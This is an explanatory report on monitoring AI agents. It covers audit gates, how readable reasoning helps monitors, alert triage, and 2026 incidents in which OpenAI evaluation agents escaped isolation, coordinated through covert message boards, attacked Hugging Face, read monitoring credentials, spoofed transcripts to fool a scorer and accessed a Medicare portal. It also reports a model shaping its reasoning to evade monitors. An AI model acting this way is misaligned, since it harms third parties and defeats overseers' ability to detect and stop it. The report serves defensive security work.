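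A language model takes much longer to answer. If each audit took, say, five seconds, auditing the four tool calls in Monday's run would add 20 seconds to its 138 seconds. A run with 200 calls would take nearly 17 minutes longer. Zhang and colleagues measured tokens rather than time, so their study doesn't show how long the gate would delay an agent.

AgentSentinel reduces waiting by settling most cases without a model. In its test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rules settled 56% of 4,990 held operations and stored verdicts settled another 14%. The auditor model handled the remaining 30%, or 2.8 queries for each tool call. Hu and colleagues couldn't get reliable timings because network delays varied too much. They allowed each process 110 seconds in total for audits, about 90% of the time an agent would wait for one tool call. Once a process has used up that time, AgentSentinel stops holding its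 operations and only logs them. The Purdue system treats a refusal to give a verdict as a reason to stop the agent. A company has to decide for each agent whether to let it continue without a verdict or stop it.

Blocking also forces the monitor to judge an unfinished run. In one of AgentSentinel's tests, an agent typed in two steps a command to change a folder's owner. The half-typed command named a different folder from the one in the task, so AgentSentinel flagged it. *AgentForesight* (2026), which studies predicting failures during a run, included a tool built to find the decisive mistake in runs known to have failed. The tool scored poorly even though it alone could read each run to the end. It often blamed an early step in runs where nothing had gone wrong, because it had learned to identify a mistake in every run. A company that wants to reuse an investigation tool as a live monitor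 should first test it on many harmless runs.

OpenAI runs a monitor on its employees' coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor reviews actions after they happen, but lower latency could eventually let it check them beforehand.

For Keller's agent, the best arrangement would probably be to review some steps in parallel and hold others for an audit. The agent reads mail and saves files constantly, so a parallel reviewer could cover those steps. Commits are rare, so holding each one for an audit would cause very little delay overall. A parallel reviewer that took ten minutes would still have finished long before Tuesday's upload, but it would have been too late if the agent had sent the file itself on Monday.

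### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If Keller's agent had written that it would fetch every customer because the supplier's message contained a request for a customer list, an auditor would have had a likely cause within seconds, without replaying the run 40 times.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. An agent performed a task, and a monitor model answered a question about what it had done after seeing only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. On average, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions. OpenAI expects highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the reasoning. Reasoning matters more when the same action could be innocent or deliberate, as when an agent does poor work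 and the monitor has to tell an honest mistake from sabotage.

This source of evidence is getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that the model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect its misbehaviour, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra writes less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often leaves out what the monitor needs. Its monitorability scores fell whether the monitor saw only the reasoning or everything.

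Most of the gap in reasoning-only scores closes when Astra writes more, except on two tests. In both, the researchers changed something in the agent's surroundings, such as adding a patient's opinion to a health question. The change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. An agent that reacted this way to a supplier's email would give an innocent explanation for the customer query in its reasoning.

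Astra is also much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI asked models to reason in a particular form, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to keep incriminating material out of it. When told to evade monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

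The overview says these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which researchers push the model to avoid detection, but the system card reports the drop in ordinary tests too. OpenAI also points out that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. But the monitor identified misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. Some of the improvement could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed, although Astra also behaved better in other tests that examined its actions.

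Other companies' models may also become harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers of a model repeatedly. This lets the model do more computation without writing it out. The experts worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

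Security teams should therefore use written reasoning where they can get it, but their most important rules should work without it. The sequence rule above, for example, needs only a row count, a new file and a commit.

### What reaches the analyst

In the illustration, the tuned gate raises 5,973 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take almost 1,000 hours, or about 124 analysts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. About 79 in 80 of the alerts would be false, which would quickly cause alert fatigue.

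Ranking alerts by severity makes their number manageable. In OpenAI's simulation, 13.62% of Astra's tasks received a minor flag, such as for overstating success, but only 0.063% received a serious one. At 100,000 runs a day, these rates would produce about 13,600 minor flags and 63 serious ones, and two analysts could read the 63. OpenAI's monitor of its employees' agents also produces few serious alerts. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding runs in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

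These are flag rates, so they don't show how many serious cases the monitors missed. OpenAI says its monitor caught everything that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice.

A classifier that needs little compute can also help decide which runs people read first. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, with a tenth of the runs flagged, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the strongest model judge found 13%. The classifier was also 3,300 times faster, though each found some cases the other missed. The comparison covered false claims of success, so it may not hold for attacks.

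Once an alert reaches an analyst, a summary by the auditor model can save time, provided the analyst can check it without reading the whole trace. For Monday's held commit, it might look like this:

```
HELD      commit of jobs/sync.yml by purchasing-agent-03     call b85e
REQUEST   summary of one supplier, from M. Keller            span 5e90
READ      message 7f31, from outside the company             span 4d19
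          (exact words of the hidden instruction)
DID       customer query, 400 rows                           span 08ea
DID       saved summary.csv                                  span c593
INFERRED  the message prompted the query                     no record
MISSING   nothing shows whether Keller knows of the job
```

Every factual line cites a record, and the important passage is quoted verbatim. Ordinary software can check that each span exists and that the quoted words occur in the message, so it can block an invented quotation before it reaches the analyst. The inference needs its own label because software can't confirm it. The last line is useful because it gives the analyst a next step, which is to call Keller. A summary that a model writes after an incident, as in Hugging Face's July investigation, needs the same references.

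Requiring evidence also changes the verdicts. When Yang and colleagues made their monitors quote the passage that proved misbehaviour, the monitors missed fewer clear violations of safety rules and permissions. They also raised many more false alarms, apparently because a model that has to find a suspicious quotation will usually find one. Quoting hardly helped with subtler misbehaviour, which was spread across a whole response. A company could avoid some of the false alarms by asking for the verdict first and the supporting records afterwards, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

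Zhang, Hu, Yang and their colleagues all scored the monitor's verdict but didn't measure what people did with the explanation, so their results don't show whether summaries help analysts make better decisions. A company could test this by giving two groups of analysts the same alerts, with summaries for only one group, and comparing their speed and mistakes. Some of the summaries should be deliberately wrong. Most testers in Anthropic's study let a plainly dangerous command through, and an analyst who has read 79 accurate summaries of harmless runs may approve the eightieth without opening any spans.

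## What monitoring showed in three incidents of 2026

For about a day in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, were investigating agents from the same test without knowing it. OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could attack software when some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's monitoring had detected signs of trouble weeks earlier.

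OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is dated 16 July, before anyone had connected the two investigations. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning.

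### Two timelines

| Date (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving each other messages on an internal server (learned later) | |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices an agent using the messages, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about network scanning. Responders trace it to an evaluation, which continues | |
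| 5 July | An outage alert leads responders to a compromised server, which they take offline | |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board (learned later) | |
| 11 July | | Agents extract data from a production system at 04:38 and run their first command there at 16:07 (learned later) |
| 13 July | | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access. The last action it later recovers is from 14:14 |
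| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 reports unusual identity-related activity. Responders start stopping the evaluation at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact | Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them |
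| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' role | |

People at OpenAI had first seen the messages about 46 days before the agents took any data from Hugging Face's production systems. They had traced an alert to the evaluation two weeks before.

### One credential for many workloads

The messages began on a server running Artifactory, a product that stores software packages. OpenAI ran the server so that agents could install packages without contacting the internet directly. Many training and evaluation jobs shared a login by design, and that login let agents save files as well as fetch packages. On 12 May an agent that couldn't find a file it needed saved a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own.

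Like svc-purchasing, the shared login may have hidden which run made each request. This is an inference, since OpenAI doesn't describe the server's logs, but it does list poor attribution of models' network actions among the risks its controls were supposed to address.

OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs on 5 and 6 July. By 8 July agents had a new message board on the rebuilt server, where they wrote messages as folder names. The examples METR quotes are well over a hundred characters long, mostly in capitals, and start with strings such as "zzASK" and "zzURGENT".

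Servers that log new folders normally record their names, so OpenAI's ordinary logs may have captured much of the conversation as it happened. If so, a simple rule that flagged very long folder names might have found it within hours. Both points are inferences, and the rule is obvious only in hindsight. A security tool that counts events by type would treat a new folder on a package server as routine.

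### What the responders knew

On 27 June, responders linked an alert about network scanning to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, has agents attack software, so an alert about suspicious network activity probably looked to them like a normal part of the test. This is again an inference, but if it's right, the alert was as hard to judge as Keller's customer query.

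On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, responders found an unauthorised account and evidence that someone had administrator-level control. They took the server offline the same day and preserved its storage. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's developer on 6 July. Responders handled the compromised server competently, but the evaluations resumed on 7 July and agents were on the internet again early on 8 July.

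According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board at that time and didn't recognize the significance of the agents' communication. Yet an internal team had seen the messages in May, and responders had identified the board eight days before the outage response. OpenAI doesn't explain why the information didn't reach the leaders.

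The report acknowledges that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. OpenAI is now setting rules for when someone must escalate such behaviour, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and specifying which teams take part and who can stop a run. Judging by these changes, it seems likely that in May and June nobody was clearly responsible for handling the finding that agents were writing to each other.

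Responders acted on the 19 July alert, but took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from a storage service, including credentials for the sensors of the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An investigator would therefore want to check that tool's later records against another source.

### Matching credentials across two companies

The two companies had no common trace, so they connected their investigations by comparing details. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored with an outside service. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked for help revoking the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

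These details worked as join keys, much as the file name `jobs/sync.yml` connects Monday's commit with Tuesday's upload. But they were accidental, and the companies would have had less to compare if the agents had used different credentials at each stage.

The companies had already been in touch on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking about its own data. If Hugging Face had sent its customers a list of the hostnames and accounts it had found, OpenAI might have recognised its server that day. This is an inference, and it assumes that Hugging Face had already identified the hostname. The list would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

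### How Hugging Face rebuilt 17,600 actions

Hugging Face says it detected the compromise using a language model that separates security signals from everyday noise. The company traced the compromise by correlating several of those signals.

The timing was less impressive. The main intrusion began on a Saturday, and almost 58 hours passed between the first extraction of production data and the last recovered action. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests, though the disclosure doesn't say so, that some signals went unanswered over the weekend.

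The company then had to find out what the agents had done. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives its reconstruction, and Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary. It worked roughly like this:

1. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside computing environment that they had used as a base.
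2. It mapped the logged actions to commands and to submissions for OpenAI's evaluation.
3. It matched them with its own records from the affected machines and services.
4. It used a language model to decipher most of the content that the agents had encrypted.

The result was about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the actions down by day:

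| Day in July | Actions |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 |

About two-thirds of the activity fell on the weekend. On Saturday, actions came every 11 seconds on average, far too fast for a person to follow line by line.

Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed requests are useful to a security team because an agent that fails hundreds of times leaves more traces than one that succeeds immediately. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, told Fortune that every destructive call the agents made to the company's cloud services used a setting that only simulates the action. A rule that looked only for completed deletions would therefore probably have raised no alerts.

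The matching step matters because the agents controlled the environment that produced the first set of logs. A command that also appears in Hugging Face's records is well supported, but for commands that never touched Hugging Face, those logs are the only evidence. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

### Why hosted models refused the logs

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted on their providers' servers. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Similar filters also refused some traces in the Purdue study, where the researchers could count a refusal as an alarm. Refusals were no use to Hugging Face, which already knew it had been attacked.

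Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days, and recommends that other companies choose and test such a model before they need one. The advice is sensible, although a small company may not have the hardware to run a large model or the staff to check its conclusions.

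### What METR and Redwood found in the messages

The investigators at OpenAI received far more text: about 1.2 million entries from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They could not read all this in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

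OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of computing credits but didn't pay METR for the work. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and METR states that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed, apart from the cases marked in the text.

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

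Agents also gave each other work. One coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received an assignment that originated with it, sometimes through other agents. The assignments were text on a package server, so they left none of the usual records of delegation. METR didn't test tracing tools, but judging from how traces work, a trace of one run would have shown an agent reading a list of folders and then changing what it was doing, and an analyst would have needed the messages and the run of whichever agent wrote them to find out why.

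The accounts differ on why the agents targeted Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators, working from the agents' actions, concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI describes the motive in much the same way. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This seems more likely, because METR found that the agents could already generate the answers they had to submit. They were trying to avoid having the scorer reject an answer they hadn't earned. The disagreement illustrates how a team can reconstruct thousands of actions accurately and still misread their purpose.

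Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 22% that no model had ever solved. A monitoring team could therefore have given runs on those tasks closer attention from the start. That would have reduced the amount to read and might have exposed the board sooner.

### Transcripts that the agents altered

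The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and some found ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

All the alterations METR saw were small tests. But its automated search missed some known cases, and larger alterations would have been harder to spot. Many transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity.

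OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR reports altered output in the transcripts it received from OpenAI. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a separate record, but neither report explains the difference.

A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these alterations, because the output was already false when the software recorded it. A record kept outside the virtual machines around the agents' sandboxes might have. Two agents had gained full control of those virtual machines, so a kernel monitor inside them would no longer be trustworthy. These are inferences, because nobody has described the records.

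The attempts were still quite easy to recognise in one respect, because setting up a false command left visible steps in the transcript and the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. METR found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, and saw no case where an agent's reasoning showed it wanted to deceive people.

### OpenAI's monitoring plan

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in its employees' coding agents. It has now extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its leading models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It is also introducing a shared minimum standard for identity, network and system monitoring across its research environments, with more sensors on individual machines and tripwires that no legitimate job should touch. Incident responders will get a tool that can stop an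 evaluation across the whole company.

The new response rules may matter more than the sensors. OpenAI wants its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the run continued because nobody thought it needed to be stopped. Under the new rules, if the monitor rated a similar alert severe enough to page someone, responders would be expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.

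OpenAI makes three claims about what its safeguards would have done:

- The reasoning monitor it now uses would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.
- Auto-review, a mode of its Codex product in which a second model checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.
- The filters that protect its public products would have flagged the agents' output in the evaluation as unsafe.

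These are OpenAI's own claims. METR didn't check them, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope of its investigation.

The first claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless runs the same monitor would have flagged. According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 20,000 of them were harmless and the monitor wrongly flagged 1%, responders would have had 200 false alarms to check. OpenAI also improved its searches after it knew what to look for.

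The second claim rests on preliminary experiments with runs from the incident itself, so those experiments don't measure false alarms either. The third is weaker evidence than it appears. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a filter that flags such work would flag agents following the rules as well as agents breaking into another company. Such filters could have blocked the whole evaluation, and OpenAI had turned them off so that it could run the evaluation.

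The organisation had already received several alerts. Without the new rule on pausing, the responders might have treated an extra one as they treated the alert of 27 June, though this is also an inference.

### Where the records failed

The problems at the two companies fall into three groups, and each calls for a different repair. Everything in the last column is inference.

| Problem | What happened | What might have changed |
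|---|---|---|
| Missing data | OpenAI's current reasoning monitor wasn't running on these evaluations | Staff could have learned of the agents' plans before 11 July |
| Missing data | Hugging Face had neither the agents' prompts nor their reasoning | It might have identified the evaluation and its owner before 16 July |
| Unjoined data | OpenAI's leaders didn't connect the messages seen in May and June with the outage in July | They might have kept the evaluations switched off after 5 July |
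| Unjoined data | Each company held details that the other could have recognised | They might have connected their investigations on 17 July |
| Data read but not acted on | Responders identified the message board on 27 June and let the run continue | Stopping it could have ended the compromise of the package server a week earlier |

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained the research model mainly responsible for the attack while agents could use the message board, and later found that agents had learned in training to use improvised channels. New runs might have started another board, as they did on 8 July. To prevent that, someone would have had to stop the run and also understand what its messages meant.

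### A British test contained within an hour

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran the July test that Goli cites. The team noticed unusual outgoing data and contained the incident within an hour. Goli's opinion piece is a second-hand source for this.

On that account, the important data was collected and read. The team may not have needed to combine much of it, because unexpected data leaving a test environment is suspicious on its own, like Tuesday's upload to an unfamiliar address. This is an inference from a very short description, and it is also unclear from it whether the hour began when the data started to leave or when someone noticed. Much more data could have got out if the hour began only when someone noticed.

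As on 27 June, monitoring detected odd network traffic and people traced it to an AI test. The British team contained the activity, while OpenAI's on-call staff let it continue. Better logs wouldn't necessarily have changed OpenAI's decision, since the responders had already found the message board.

### An Australian portal and a twelve-week wait

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The notice came 84 days later, on 10 September, but these dates don't show when OpenAI found out.

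The delay could therefore belong to any of the three groups. If OpenAI had no record of which run reached the portal, the data was missing. If it had the transcript but nobody had linked it to the portal, the data was unjoined. If someone had understood the transcript but waited to report it, the data was read but not acted on.

There is some reason to suspect the second. By late August, OpenAI had searched millions of earlier training and evaluation runs for signs of misbehaviour, and that search could have found an access from June that nobody had noticed. This is an inference, and even if it is right, some of the wait could have come after the discovery.

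The access took place about three weeks after an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. The dates alone don't show whether the agent at the portal used the same route, but if it did, closing that route in May would have prevented the access.

The portal's operator could have detected the visit independently, but its own records might not have pointed to an agent or to OpenAI. An early notice would have told the operator which log entries to examine. By September, some of those entries may have been close to deletion. If the operator kept detailed access logs for 90 days, for example, it had six days left to save the entries from 18 June.
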